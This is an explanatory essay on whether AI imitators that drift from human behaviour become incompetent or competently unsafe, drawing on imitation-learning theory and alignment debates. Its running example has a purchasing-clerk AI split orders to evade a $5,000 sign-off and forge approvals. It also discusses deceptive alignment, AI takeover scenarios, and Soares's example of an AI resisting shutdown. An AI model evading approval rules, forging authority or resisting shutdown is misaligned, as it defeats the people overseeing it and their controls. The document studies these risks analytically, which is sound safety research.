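# Whether an AI that imitates humans becomes incompetent or competently unsafe when it drifts from human behaviour

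## How an imitator drifts and the ways it can fail

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a model learns to act from records of someone else acting. Engineers collect demonstrations, such as a driver's steering movements or a large body of human writing, and adjust the model until its predictions match what the people did. The model is called the imitator, and the person or group it learnt from is called the demonstrator. Imitation is among the oldest and most popular ways to train robots. Applied to text, it also produces the language models that today's AI assistants are built on.

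Imitators make small errors. In a long task, each error changes the situation the imitator acts in next, and after enough errors it may face a situation its demonstrator never faced. This is called drift. A situation is off-distribution if it is absent from or very rare in the training data.

Researchers disagree about what an imitator does once it has drifted far from human behaviour. Some expect it to become mostly incoherent and do little damage. Others worry that it could keep its competence but lose its restraint, turning a tolerable copy of a person into something capable and unsafe. Competence here is the ability to choose actions that reliably bring about some outcome. Restraint is the set of limits people observe while pursuing a goal, such as stopping, asking, obeying rules and not seizing resources. An imitator learns both from the same records of human behaviour, but nothing guarantees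 that both will last equally long in situations the records don't cover.

The dispute is about systems trained only to imitate. Most assistants and agents that people use are post-trained, meaning they were trained further after learning to predict text, often by reinforcement learning (training on rewards for good results). Evidence about them is therefore only indirectly relevant.

### Two forms of imitation and one loop

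Behaviour cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning. An engineer splits a record of the demonstrator's behaviour into situations and the action the demonstrator took in each, then trains a model to predict the action from the situation. This is ordinary supervised learning, the same procedure used to train a model to label photographs.

Next-token prediction does the same for text. The situation is all the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Training selects the model that gives the highest total log-probability to the tokens people wrote. The model's probability for a whole passage is the product of its probabilities for each token given the ones before. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, treat next-token prediction as a special case of behaviour cloning,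 so results about one often carry over to the other.

Both forms have the same gap between training and use. During training, the model predicts the 300th token of a passage from 299 tokens that a human wrote. In use, it predicts the 300th token from a passage that it has largely written itself, including any mistakes. A robot or an office agent is in the same loop, because its actions change the physical or social world that supplies its next input. Supervised learning normally assumes that a model's predictions don't affect its later inputs. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that imitation breaks this assumption, and that a single mistake can lead the learner to observations quite unlike any in the demonstrations.

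Suppose an AI is trained to imitate purchasing clerks from the logs of human clerks who read stock requests, compared quotes, placed orders with approved suppliers, recorded deliveries and asked a manager to sign off anything above $5,000. If at each step the imitator has a 0.5% chance of doing something the human clerks would not have done, its chance of getting through 400 steps without a departure is 0.995^400, or about 13%. So about 87% of runs depart at least once, and half do so by step 139. The 0.5% rate has to hold only until the first departure, so these figures don't depend on what the imitator does afterwards.

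Most departures will be trivial. An oddly worded email to a supplier doesn't change the ledger, and the next step looks much like one from the logs. But suppose the imitator records a pallet of paper as delivered when the lorry never came. The ledger now contradicts the warehouse count, and every later step relies on the ledger. Human clerks almost never left their books in that state, so the logs contain few examples of what to do next, and the imitator's chance of a further departure is probably no longer 0.5%.

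### How much drift can cost

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic bound on the damage from drift. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1 under any chosen measure. Let ε be the probability that the imitator's action differs from the demonstrator's, averaged over the situations the demonstrator encounters. Then the imitator's expected total loss exceeds the demonstrator's by at most T²ε.

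The two factors of T are the number of chances to slip and the number of steps a slip can spoil. At each of the T steps, the imitator has at most an ε chance of making its first slip. After that, it may stay in unfamiliar situations until the end of the run. We can't predict its behaviour there from ε, so a cautious calculation assigns every remaining step the maximum loss of 1.

For the clerk, T is 400 and ε is 0.005, so the bound is 800. The worst possible cost over 400 steps is 400, so the bound is useless here, as it is for any run longer than 1/ε, or 200 steps. Calculated directly, the expected cost is about 228 if every step from the first departure onwards costs 1, and about 2 if the imitator recovers at once from each departure. Its error rate in familiar situations is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how it behaves in unfamiliar ones.

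The quadratic growth does occur in some tasks. Ross and colleagues report an example due to Kääriäinen in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the item before, with error rate ε when the previous item is correct. With the clerk's numbers, their formula for the expected number of mistakes gives about 151 in 400 steps. The formula fits a two-valued sequence in which one slip makes every later item wrong until a second slip makes them right again. After its first slip, the model still applies the rule it learnt as reliably as before, but to the wrong input.

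An imitator that can practise can have a better guarantee. If ε is measured over the situations the imitator itself reaches, and a single wrong action adds at most u to the cost of the remaining run when the demonstrator takes over from there, then the extra cost is at most uTε. Where a human could recover in a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. Ross and colleagues' training method, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), works towards this guarantee by running the imitator, asking the demonstrator for the right action in each situation it reached, and training again on the enlarged data. A model that learns from a fixed set of human text can't get these corrections.

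Without such help, how fast errors compound depends partly on whether actions are continuous or discrete. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that when actions are continuous quantities, such as the forces on a robot's joints, execution error can exceed training error by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even when the physical system damps out disturbances. In their simulation of one such system, every learned imitator ended with larger errors than applying no control at all. The theorem covers imitators that are smooth and deterministic, or nearly so, and the problem eases when the imitator commits to several actions at a time or when the demonstrations are sufficiently spread out. For discrete actions such as tokens, error grows at most polynomially with the length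 of the task.

The result can be even better for text. Rohatgi and colleagues recount that if some model in the class that training searches over matches the demonstrator exactly, next-token training brings the imitator's distribution over whole passages close to the demonstrator's. The gap shrinks as training data grow and does not depend on the passage's length. This condition is strong, since no model of limited size is likely to match the distribution of all text on the internet. Without it, the trained model's squared distance from the demonstrator can grow in proportion to the passage's length, even though the class contains a much better model. This limit applies to any method that adds up a loss token by token.

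None of this settles whether a drifting imitator is incompetent or unsafe. The T²ε bound limits total cost, and its derivation assumes nothing about what the imitator does after a slip. One clerk might send suppliers gibberish for 200 steps while another quietly evaded the sign-off rule for 200 steps, and both could incur the same total cost. The total also depends on how cost is defined. If the firm counts only empty shelves, the rule-breaking clerk may incur no cost.

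The guarantee for whole passages is more relevant to the question because it holds for any score between 0 and 1 assigned to a run, including one that measures restraint. If a run scores 1 when it contains no forbidden payment and 0 otherwise, the imitator's rate of clean runs can fall short of the human rate by at most the distance between the two distributions. But the guarantee applies only to runs that begin the way the training runs began, and a distance of 0.05, small for most purposes, still allows a forbidden payment in one run out of twenty.

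### Two axes of robustness

*2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019) proposes measuring robustness, the degree to which a system keeps working in new situations, on two axes, roughly "capabilities" and "alignment", rather than as a single number. Mikulik suggested this while working with colleagues on models that learn to pursue an objective of their own during training. A system whose capabilities fail to carry over to a new situation simply breaks, while one that keeps its capabilities but not its objective will competently achieve something its makers did not want. Both score badly on the usual single scale, but Mikulik thought the second failure was more dangerous in general, because a capable enough system might hinder attempts to shut it down. More robustness is therefore not always better, and for some systems it would be preferable to be totally confused in new situations than to skilfully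 pursue the wrong objective.

Mikulik notes that the two kinds of failure match a distinction the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had already drawn. In a benign failure, the system performs poorly when it meets something new, but does not apply its intelligence to an unintended goal. In a malign failure, it stays competent and serves an unintended goal. Christiano thought malign failures were less likely. The distinction is not always clear. If a system guesses slightly wrongly what people want and then searches hard for the plan that best satisfies its guess, the initial mistake leads it to work competently against their interests.

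Mikulik conceded that the two axes do not yet correspond to anything one can measure, and readers of the note raised the same problem. Any record of behaviour that fits a poor planner with the right goal will also fit a perfect planner with a strange goal. One reader suggested inferring the goal from the system's behaviour in the new situation, then counting how much training a fresh system needs to do equally well at it. Another replied that people routinely tell incompetence from bad intent because they have more than the record and can experiment, for example by prompting the model differently or training it a little further. The reply seems right for many practical cases, but it also means that a transcript of a failed run alone is often weak evidence about which kind of failure it was.

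### Four ways the clerk's run can go on

Nobody gave the purchasing model any objective except to do what clerks do. For an imitator like this, it is more natural to define the second axis by whether the model keeps the clerks' restraint than by whether it keeps a goal. The model can keep or lose either its competence or its restraint, so there are four ways it can continue once the ledger doesn't match the warehouse.

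| | Restraint kept | Restraint lost |
|---|---|---|
| **Competence kept** | The imitator traces the mismatch to the missing pallet, phones the supplier, corrects the ledger and carries on. | It keeps the shelves full by splitting large orders so that each stays under $5,000, and writes the manager's approval itself when an order will not split. |
| **Competence lost** | It cannot reconcile the books, places no more orders and asks the manager for help. | It pays some invoices twice, skips others, and orders from unapproved suppliers in quantities that serve no purpose. |

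Only the top right outcome is a malign failure in Christiano's sense. The firm wanted full shelves, but not at any price, and the imitator is now skilfully pursuing them at any price.

The two outcomes in the bottom row are benign failures in Christiano's sense, meaning that no unintended goal lies behind them, but both can do harm. Double payments lose money, and how much depends on the imitator's access to the accounts and how soon somebody checks. Even the clerk that stops and asks can do harm if it buys insulin for a hospital and the manager is away for the weekend. In robotics, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) observe in *Physical AI* that a failed attempt may damage an object or leave the robot in a state from which its plan cannot continue. Christiano also allowed that a benign failure could be catastrophic where the stakes are high enough. Incoherence does limit the harm somewhat,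 because an imitator placing random orders would not adapt when the bank blocks a card, whereas one competently evading the sign-off rule might.

Competence in a strange situation is not a bad sign in itself, either. In the top left outcome, the best of the four, the imitator is competent enough to bring the books back to a state the logs cover, which ends the drift. An imitator that recovers well can run for a long time at a cost close to 2 rather than 228.

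Restraint also depends on some competence. Plaut, of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, has set out a research agenda on agents that act cautiously in unfamiliar situations, for example by asking for help. Its first question is how an agent can detect that a situation is unfamiliar. An imitator could lose this skill along with its others. A clerk that can no longer add up an order cannot tell whether the order is over $5,000. So the bottom left outcome, in which the imitator loses skill but stays cautious, may be hard to get from imitation alone unless the demonstrations often show people getting confused and stopping.

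It can take an experiment to tell whether a model is incompetent or competently unsafe. A string of orders at $4,900, just under the firm's limit, might be evasion, or the model might be stuck repeating itself. If the firm lowers the limit to $3,000 and the orders drop to $2,900, the model is adjusting its orders to get round the rule.

### The imitator as a trusted base

Some proposals for safer AI use an imitator as a component, so their designers need to know which of these outcomes to expect. The best known is the quantilizer, devised by Jessica Taylor at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies AI risk. A quantilizer takes a trusted base distribution of actions, ranks the actions by a score, and samples at random from the top-scoring fraction q instead of always taking the best one. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that the base might weight each action by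 how likely a human is to perform it, so that the score favours useful results and the base favours ordinary ones. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives the formal version for human demonstrations. With q = 1 the quantilizer is the imitator itself, and as q approaches 0 it becomes an optimizer that picks the highest-scoring action the base ever takes. In between, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base, so for any non-negative measure of harm, the expected harm is at most 1/q times the base's.

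That guarantee depends on the base, which drift can change in the middle of a run. Suppose that on familiar ground the purchasing imitator forges an approval once in 100,000 decisions. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 then does so at most once in 1,000. If drift raises the imitator's own rate to one in 500, the quantilizer's ceiling rises to one in five, and the formula can't be used to detect the change. Whether the quantilizer gets near that ceiling depends on what the drifted imitator produces. If it produces mostly noise, the top-scoring hundredth will be mostly useless. If it still produces competent plans but has lost the clerks' scruples, the quantilizer will tend to select plans that break rules, since breaking a rule is often the quickest way to fill a shelf. This kind of selection can make a rare behaviour common. Quantilizers can have problems even before any drift. Carey notes that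 those built by behaviour cloning have only samples from the true base, and only approximate the distribution to which the theorem applies. A model may also be unable to do a task in the human way at all. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* describes an AI that can solve Sudoku, but not by human methods. When trained to imitate a person's solutions, it usually fills in the grid wrongly, which leaves a quantilizer few correct grids to choose from.

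## Arguments that a drifting imitator is harmless

People have offered three main arguments that a drifting imitator would do little damage. They concern where a trained model's intelligence comes from, what human behaviour looks like, and how much an imitator can learn after training. The arguments are independent, and some reach much stronger conclusions than others, so it helps to write each one out as premises and a conclusion.

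### Intelligence only where training exercised it

Christiano put forward the argument about intelligence in 2018. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters by small amounts in whatever direction reduces its error on the training data. On Christiano's view, nothing else makes the model intelligent. The argument then runs roughly like this:

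1. A part of the model becomes intelligent only if gradient descent has shaped it to do something useful on the training data.
2. Gradient descent cannot shape a part that never, or hardly ever, affects what the model does on that data.
3. A malign failure takes intelligence, because the system has to pursue an unintended goal competently.
4. Therefore a malign failure must reuse machinery that was active in training, under new conditions that make it behave badly.

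Suppose the purchasing clerk's network contains a block of parameters that never affected a prediction during training. Those parameters are still close to their random initial values. If drift caused them to affect the network's output, the clerk would place random orders rather than embezzle money.

If most of a model's behaviour in strange situations came from neglected parts like these, drift would lead to benign failure. The "aligned or benign" conjecture, a later restatement of the argument, is more general. It holds that when an agent trained on a suitable objective gets too far from its training situations to stay aligned, it won't act intelligently either. If so, anything that made the clerk lose its scruples would also take away the skill it needs to get round the sign-off rule.

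The conjecture is much stronger than Christiano's own conclusion. Christiano was writing about transparency, the effort to understand a model by looking inside it, and inferred that inspectors might find the parts of a model that would cause a malign failure by watching it process ordinary training data. When a reader objected that this assumed models would not generalise well beyond that data, Christiano denied assuming it and claimed only that any intelligent part of a model must do something during training. In Christiano's illustration, aliens breed humans to solve mathematical problems. The humans solve every problem they get, but perhaps only because they expect to die otherwise, and they would behave very differently if they saw a chance to escape. They would use the same intelligence to escape that they had used to solve the problems. Christiano also warned that this line of reasoning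 was subtle and easy to get wrong.

The conjecture follows from the fourth step only if machinery stays tied to the situations in which training exercised it. That may be roughly true of a small network trained on one narrow task, but it is less plausible for general skills, which training exercises almost everywhere. The purchasing clerk does arithmetic, drafts persuasive emails and anticipates what a manager will check on nearly every order. Gradient descent has therefore shaped those skills across a wide range of contexts, and they may well still work when the ledger doesn't match the stock in the warehouse. Splitting a $12,000 order into three of $4,000 takes only division and knowledge of the limit. If the logs include the managers' replies, and the model learnt to predict the whole log, it has also been trained to write approvals.

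There is also a small counterexample to the conjecture. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) describes an agent that learnt a video game in which the only reward was for collecting a coin, which was always at the end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level. It had lost the intended goal but kept its skill at getting through the level. This agent learnt from rewards, not by imitation, and moving a coin is a mild change compared with what a long drift might bring, so the example can't settle what drifting imitators do. It is still consistent with Christiano's fourth step, because the agent used only skills it had practised.

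The reply about general skills applies to restraint too. If human clerks in many kinds of situation ask before doing anything unusual, gradient descent has shaped that habit broadly as well. The argument from exercised machinery therefore doesn't settle whether competence or restraint will last longer. We can still infer from it that a drifting imitator is unlikely to suddenly show a skill unrelated to its training. It also gives some reason to expect that narrowly trained imitators will break down harmlessly more often than models trained on a large share of all human writing.

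### Seizing power would be a bad imitation

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (AI Magazine), Cohen and Hutter (2025) start from what training aims for rather than how it works. They consider only one outcome, in which an imitator gains total control over humanity and then causes or allows human extinction.

1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. Very few humans who did gain it would accept human extinction.
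3. So an imitator that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of any human, and easy to tell apart from one.
4. An advanced imitator will probably imitate humans well.
5. Therefore an advanced imitator will probably not do both.

Cohen and Hutter argue that anyone who predicts a catastrophe should have to justify every step of the story, because training pushes the imitator towards being indistinguishable from a human, which is a safe target. They devote most of their paper to answering six such stories, including ones by David Krueger and Gwern Branwen. Several involve a planner hidden inside the imitator. Eliezer Yudkowsky, for instance, has pointed out that a model able to simulate a human reasoning from ends to means must contain that ability somewhere. Cohen and Hutter reply that a planning routine takes a goal, a list of available actions and a model of their effects, and produces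 only a plan. An imitator that runs such a routine to work out what a person would type next has no reason to give it the goal of taking over the computer it runs on.

Another of the six is deceptive alignment, an idea from Evan Hubinger and colleagues, in which a hidden planner imitates people faithfully during training so that gradient descent does not alter it, then pursues its own goal afterwards. Cohen and Hutter answer that during training such a planner would contribute only repeated approval of the accurate imitation, which a constant could supply, so gradient descent should erode the planner or repurpose its parameters. They don't consider this argument conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built. Like Christiano's second premise, it relies on the idea that training does not maintain parts that contribute nothing.

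These rebuttals may well succeed, but a drifting imitator can go wrong without a hidden planner, just by misjudging what a person would do in a situation no person has been in. The main argument also doesn't cover smaller harms. Clerks sometimes split orders and forge signatures, and an accurate imitator would do so at the same rate.

#### Whether people lacked the ability or the will

Vasco Grilo posted a draft by Cohen and Hutter on the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2024, and Matthew Barnett replied that the thesis was right but the argument for it was weak. Barnett wrote that no human has taken control of humanity because no human has been able to, which is no evidence that people would decline if they could. There are no data on what a person would do after suddenly acquiring such power. Similarly, logs from clerks who never had the manager's password can't show what those clerks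 would have done with it.

Grilo answered that most people don't try to gain that much power. Someone who receives $10 million would sooner put it in an index fund than take large risks to turn it into $10 trillion, because further wealth adds less and less to their happiness. A good imitator would share this attitude. People also tend to acquire power gradually, so an imitator that gained it very quickly would already be behaving unlike a human. And there would probably be many imitators, which would limit one another.

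Barnett accepted that an imitator would probably share people's diminishing interest in extra wealth, and so would avoid very large risks. But Barnett thought people gain power gradually more because of their limited abilities than because of what they want, and would have been surprised if fewer than one person in ten wanted $10 trillion without broad consent, if they could get and keep it. If that guess is right, faithful imitation is not very reassuring. Suppose 20 separate runs of an imitator get such an opportunity, each copying a person drawn at random. The chance that at least one run takes it is about 88% if one person in ten would, and about 18% if only one in a hundred would.

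Some data do exist on how people with great power behave. In a 2025 discussion of a different proposal, one commenter observed that humans cooperate fairly well when their power is roughly equal, but have a dreadful record when a few become much more powerful than the rest, and that very few dictatorships work out well for anyone outside the dictator's circle. People who become dictators are not a random sample, so this record probably overstates how badly an average person would behave. It is still the closest evidence available, and it supports Barnett's view.

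The premise about extinction holds up better. Grilo pointed out that someone who accepted extinction would be accepting their own death and that of their family and friends. Barnett was also fairly confident that most people would refuse, but stressed that this was an extrapolation. Geoffrey Miller objected that some people do want mass death, including some religious extremists and radical environmentalists. Grilo replied that such groups are unlikely to train the most powerful models, and that many people who call for fewer humans would not kill anyone to achieve this. That reply is only partly convincing for language models. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* that these models learn to mimic a group of people, not a single person. Extremists' writing may be in the data whoever trains the model, and a model given a text that begins in an extremist's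 voice tends to continue in that voice.

#### Whether advanced imitators imitate well in new situations

Drift gives the most reason to doubt the fourth premise, that an advanced imitator will imitate humans well. Training makes this likely in familiar situations but does little to ensure it in rare ones. Next-token training minimises the average loss over the training data, so each kind of situation counts in proportion to how often it occurs. Suppose one kind makes up a millionth of the data, and the imitator gives the human's choice there a probability 22,000 times too low. Its loss in those cases is higher by the natural logarithm of 22,000, which is about 10, so its average loss rises by only 0.00001. If the situation never occurs in the data, errors there don't affect the average at all.

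By the first premise, total control over humanity is a situation of this kind. No demonstrator has been in it or anywhere near it, so the data can't have taught the imitator directly what a person would do there. The best reply is that an imitator has to start in an ordinary situation. If it behaves like a person at every step, it won't hoard accounts or deceive its managers more than people do, so it won't reach a position from which it could take over. This reply is strong for an imitator that stays in familiar situations but weaker for one that has drifted, because it has already departed from human behaviour without needing to take any deliberate step towards power.

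In their answer to Krueger, Cohen and Hutter give a reason to expect good imitation beyond the data. A model that acts like a human in most contexts and like something else in a few special ones is more complicated than a model that acts like a human throughout, and learning methods tend to favour simple explanations. That makes a separate, well-formed alternative to human behaviour less likely. But an imitator of limited size only approximates people, and an approximation can get steadily worse without any special exception built into it. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell, 2025) describes a problem with using a purely predictive model to keep a more ambitious agent in check.

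Even if a bad imitation is easy to detect, that offers less protection after training. During training, the loss measures the error in each prediction, and gradient descent reduces it. Once an AI clerk is at work, nobody computes a loss, because no human is doing the same job alongside it for comparison. Asking the manager would expose a forged approval, but someone has to ask, ideally before the supplier ships the goods.

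### A ceiling on what an imitator can learn

The argument about learning came up in 2025 in the comments on a proposal by Cole Wyeth, an alignment researcher. Wyeth wanted to pair a person with an AI adviser slightly smarter than the person, under rules designed to stop bad advice from doing harm. An imitator would then learn from a record of what the pair did, take the person's place and consult a still smarter adviser, and so on upwards. For the safety of the imitation step, Wyeth relied on Cohen and Hutter's case. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, objected that this step would throw away a great deal of capability. As an argument about safety, the objection comes to this:

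1. People master new fields, and create them, by learning over weeks, months and years.
2. An imitator with fixed parameters can capture what people know at a given time, but not the process by which they go on learning.
3. A system could not gain decisive power over humanity without a great deal of new learning of this kind.
4. Therefore a pure imitator will not become a catastrophic threat.

Byrnes proposed a thought experiment to clarify the second premise. AlphaZero, a program that learns chess by playing against itself, stops training at an Elo rating of 2500, about the level of a grandmaster. A second network is trained on the full record of how AlphaZero improved from 0 to 2500, and is then frozen. The test is whether the frozen network can continue the improvement to 3500, far beyond any human. Byrnes was sure that it could not. Wyeth agreed about existing methods but thought a future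 imitator could do it, given a chess simulator and about as many games as AlphaZero would play. Such an imitator would learn because the humans it imitates learn, and it would learn the way they do.

Branwen thought Byrnes overrated the difficulty, and sketched how a language model might teach itself Go. The model would write out about 200 board positions as text, enough for its 14 most promising moves and 14 replies to each. It would estimate how good each position was, correct its earlier estimates using the later ones, and update its parameters on the result. Byrnes had no particular objection to this, but replied that a system that improves by updating itself on its own analysis is no longer learning purely by imitation, so Cohen and Hutter's argument no longer covers it. Byrnes gave the example of a Pac-Man agent that first learns from players who are kind to the ghosts, but would soon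 stop being kind to them once it continued training for a high score.

The fullest version of the argument is in Byrnes (2026), *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could search every possible program, find the one that produced the behaviour it observed, and run it, including the part that learns. Real imitators choose from a far smaller set of programs. If engineers train a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, to imitate another network as it learns an Atari game over a million iterations, training can only find the transformer that comes closest. With its parameters frozen, that transformer has to reproduce the effects of a million changes to the other network's parameters. Byrnes grants that a language model can imitate a person today, and the same person after a month of studying an unfamiliar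 branch of mathematics. On this view, though, it can't imitate the month of study, at least not in a way that would extend to someone spending years building a field absent from the training data. A model can also learn from the text it is given, which may reproduce a few steps of real learning but not millions.

Commenters on the post questioned how much this rules out. One described an agent that records facts in a database and looks them up later. Another pointed to a 2026 method from the company Sakana AI that turns new documents directly into adjustments to a model's parameters. Byrnes did not count either as the relevant kind of learning, which builds new ways of understanding the world as well as storing information. Developers disagree about how hard this kind of learning will be to achieve. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called its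 absence a "huge huge problem" and the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more optimistic. Even if developers solve the problem, the limit on pure imitators may remain, because the solution could involve training on something other than human behaviour.

If there is a ceiling on an imitator's ability, it is higher than the ability of the best individual in the data. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on chess games and found that it sometimes outperformed every player it had learnt from. Abreu and colleagues examined how this can happen, using simulated experts who wrote about invented facts. When each of 100 experts knew only a fifth of the facts and their errors were independent, a model trained on their writing answered over 80% of questions correctly if it always gave its most probable answer,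 because the errors largely cancelled out, as in a majority vote. When the model instead sampled answers in proportion to their probabilities, it was about as accurate as a single expert. They also describe how a model could answer questions that none of its experts could, and that never appeared in training, by combining facts known to different experts.

Pooling knowledge in this way is different from founding a new science, so these results don't refute the second premise. They do weaken the third, because an imitator that combined the knowledge of virologists, lawyers and programmers might be able to do great harm without discovering anything new.

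A human clerk who found the company's books in a state nobody had seen before might be confused for a week but understand them after three months. If Byrnes is right, an imitator in the same position would never understand them, and the longer the run went on, the further it would fall behind what a person would have worked out. That would make benign failure more likely in long runs through very unfamiliar situations. This limit on learning offers little protection against an AI clerk that splits orders to stay under $5,000, because that scheme takes about a minute to learn.

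### Safety from weakness and safety from human-like motives

In the discussion of Cohen and Hutter's draft, Barnett said an imitator might be safe because it is too weak to do much damage, or because it is strong but has roughly the same goals as people. Barnett thought imitators were probably safe because they were weak, but doubted that anyone should rely on weakness alone in the long run, since one could make almost any AI safe by limiting what it can do.

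An imitator might be safe because it is weak or because its motives are human-like, and drift affects these two kinds of safety differently. An imitator that is weak because its parameters are fixed stays weak however far it drifts and whatever goals it comes to pursue. But developers have a strong incentive to remove that weakness, for instance by adding reinforcement learning or some form of continual learning, and doing so would also remove the protection. Human-like motives could protect people even from a powerful imitator, but only as long as the motives carry over to new situations, and drift puts that in doubt.

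The two arguments are also hard to combine in defence of the same system, because Cohen and Hutter's relies on imitators being faithful, while the ceiling argument relies on their being unfaithful over long periods. Someone who accepts the ceiling has to give up the premise that advanced imitators imitate well over months of work, and can only hope that their errors make them incompetent rather than unsafe. Wyeth suggested a way to keep both arguments. If AI systems never learn to generalise well to new situations, they will be much less dangerous. If they do learn, Wyeth saw no reason why imitators should lag far behind, so they would imitate well in new situations too. But this reasoning assumes that generalisation is a single quantity. On Mikulik's two axes of robustness, an imitator could generalise well in skill and badly in restraint, which neither of Wyeth's cases covers.

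It is also unclear how human-like an AI's motives would have to be for it to be safe. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* discusses the worry that AIs will end up with a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high reward in training, and so will be too alien to be safe, especially once they are more powerful or face unfamiliar inputs. This worry applies less to a pure imitator, because it is trained to match people rather than to get results. But a model can match people's behaviour without having their motives. It might predict that a clerk will ask for approval because clerks usually do so at that point, without representing any reason for asking. It would then have no basis for deciding whether to ask when the ledger was unlike any log it had seen.

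Even real human motives change as people learn. Wyeth's proposal assumes that a person can become a better reasoner while keeping the same values. One commenter disagreed from experience, describing themselves as "quite unaligned with my past self" after throwing off years of conditioning and state propaganda. An imitator that learnt as people do would presumably sometimes change its values in the same way, even if it imitated perfectly.

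## Arguments that competence outlasts restraint

Records of human behaviour show what people did but seldom why. A model can fit these records with a wrong account of the reasons, and the error may appear only in situations the records don't cover. Several arguments that restraint fails before competence start from this problem.

### A planner without the human's limits

Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, applied the point to planning. People plan, so a flexible model that copies their decisions and prefers simple explanations should learn something close to their planning process, though probably not exactly that process. A person might plan only a limited time ahead, or want only a limited amount of something, and the model might learn to plan without that limit. Krueger thought such a planner would probably be dangerous, because resources and freedom from interference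 help with almost any goal that a system pursues for long enough.

Suppose human purchasing clerks consider only the next 20 working days when they decide how to spend their time. The table shows the hours saved by each of three options, for a planner with that limit and for one without it.

| Option | Cost | Saving | 20-day planner | Planner with no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chase a late delivery | 2 hours | Half an hour a day for 10 days | +3 | +3 |
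| Look for a faster courier | 3 hours | 1 hour a day for 2 days | −1 | −1 |
| Get permanent authority to approve its own orders | 40 hours | 1 hour a day from then on | −20 | +210 after 250 working days, and rising |

If the logs contain only choices like the first two, both planners match the clerks perfectly. They differ only when the third option comes up. Escaping the manager's sign-off takes 40 days to be worth the effort, so the 20-day planner accepts the sign-off and the planner with no limit escapes it. A limit on ambition can disappear in the same way. If clerks would stop improving stock levels once the shelves were 98% full, but the shelves in the logs never got past 95%, the logs contain no example of clerks stopping.

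A preference for simplicity makes this worse, because a planner with no limit on its horizon is shorter to describe. Specifying a horizon between 1 and 1,000 days takes about 10 bits, so a learner that halves an explanation's starting probability for each extra bit would favour "no limit" by about 1,000 to 1. Nothing in these logs would reverse that preference.

Cohen and Hutter reply that a system clever enough to take over the world should be able to tell human plans from optimal ones. Nobody has ever planned optimally, if that means securing control of everything just to be sure. Even thorough human work, such as agonising for hours over the wording of a paper, looks different. They think the argument uses "competence" in two incompatible senses, to mean ordinary good work when explaining what the model learns and world conquest when explaining what it does. They also consider a sloppier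 learner, which might settle on the wrong planner because it differs so little from the right one. But training scores each explanation on its own fit to the data, so an advanced learner will probably find a slightly different explanation if it fits better.

This reply works well wherever there are relevant data. Suppose the logs also record a clerk turning down permanent signing authority, and that the 20-day planner gave this refusal a probability of 99% while the planner with no limit gave it 1%. One such entry favours the 20-day planner by 99 to 1, and two favour it by 9,801 to 1, which outweighs the higher prior probability that the planner with no limit has because it is simpler. Human writing contains many examples of people failing to plan for the long run, so a language model is unlikely to learn to represent people as planners with no time limit.

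The reply is weaker in situations the data don't cover, because no log entry there separates one explanation from another. Even a model that knows people are short-sighted may not know why clerks left the manager's authority alone. They may have found the paperwork tedious, feared dismissal or thought the rule was sensible. Krueger noted that people may also act on context the model lacks, such as a colleague's warning that never reached the logs. All these reasons are human and fit the logs equally well, but they lead to different behaviour when the paperwork takes only a second or nobody is checking. The reply therefore makes a planner with no limits unlikely, at least in a model trained on broad data. It doesn't rule out a planner with ordinary human limits that has learnt the wrong reason for one of them, and that mistake would be enough to make a clerk split orders.

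A reader of Krueger's post suggested training the imitator against a discriminator, a second model that tries to tell the imitator's actions from a person's. If the imitator took over the laboratory by force, even a mediocre discriminator could tell that the person wouldn't have done that. Krueger did not expect to have a near-perfect discriminator in practice. A discriminator would also have to judge situations for which it had no human example, so it would face the same problem as the imitator. Krueger was unsure how much the issue mattered, though, and allowed that mistakes in imitating a person might be fairly harmless, or that engineers might choose a type of model that can't easily represent a planner.

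### Whether skill generalises further than alignment

Krueger's worry resembles a broader claim, that capabilities generalise further than alignment. Alignment here means a system's tendency to do what its makers intend, including showing restraint. Nate Soares of MIRI argued for this claim in 2022, for future AI systems in general. He expects that at some point a system will become able to master fields far outside its training, like physics, bioengineering and psychology. He calls this a "sharp left turn", and expects that whatever kept the system aligned until then will fail to carry over.

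The main reason to expect competence to outlast restraint is that many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. Those lessons share a simple logical structure, so training tends to produce general competence from many starting points. But general competence can serve almost any goal, and nothing comparably strong pulls the goal towards what people want. Soares also thinks that growing competence damages alignment. In one imagined example, a team trains an AI to let certain characters remove it from video games, finds that it answers moral questions well, and concludes that alignment was easy. Once the AI can reason more generally about its situation, it works out that being shut down would interfere with its aims, and this overrides its trained habit of allowing it.

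Soares's central analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that had many descendants, which led them to enjoy food and sex. When their descendants became clever enough to understand genetic fitness, they didn't adopt it as a goal. They still enjoyed food and sex, and they invented condoms, which let them have sex without having children.

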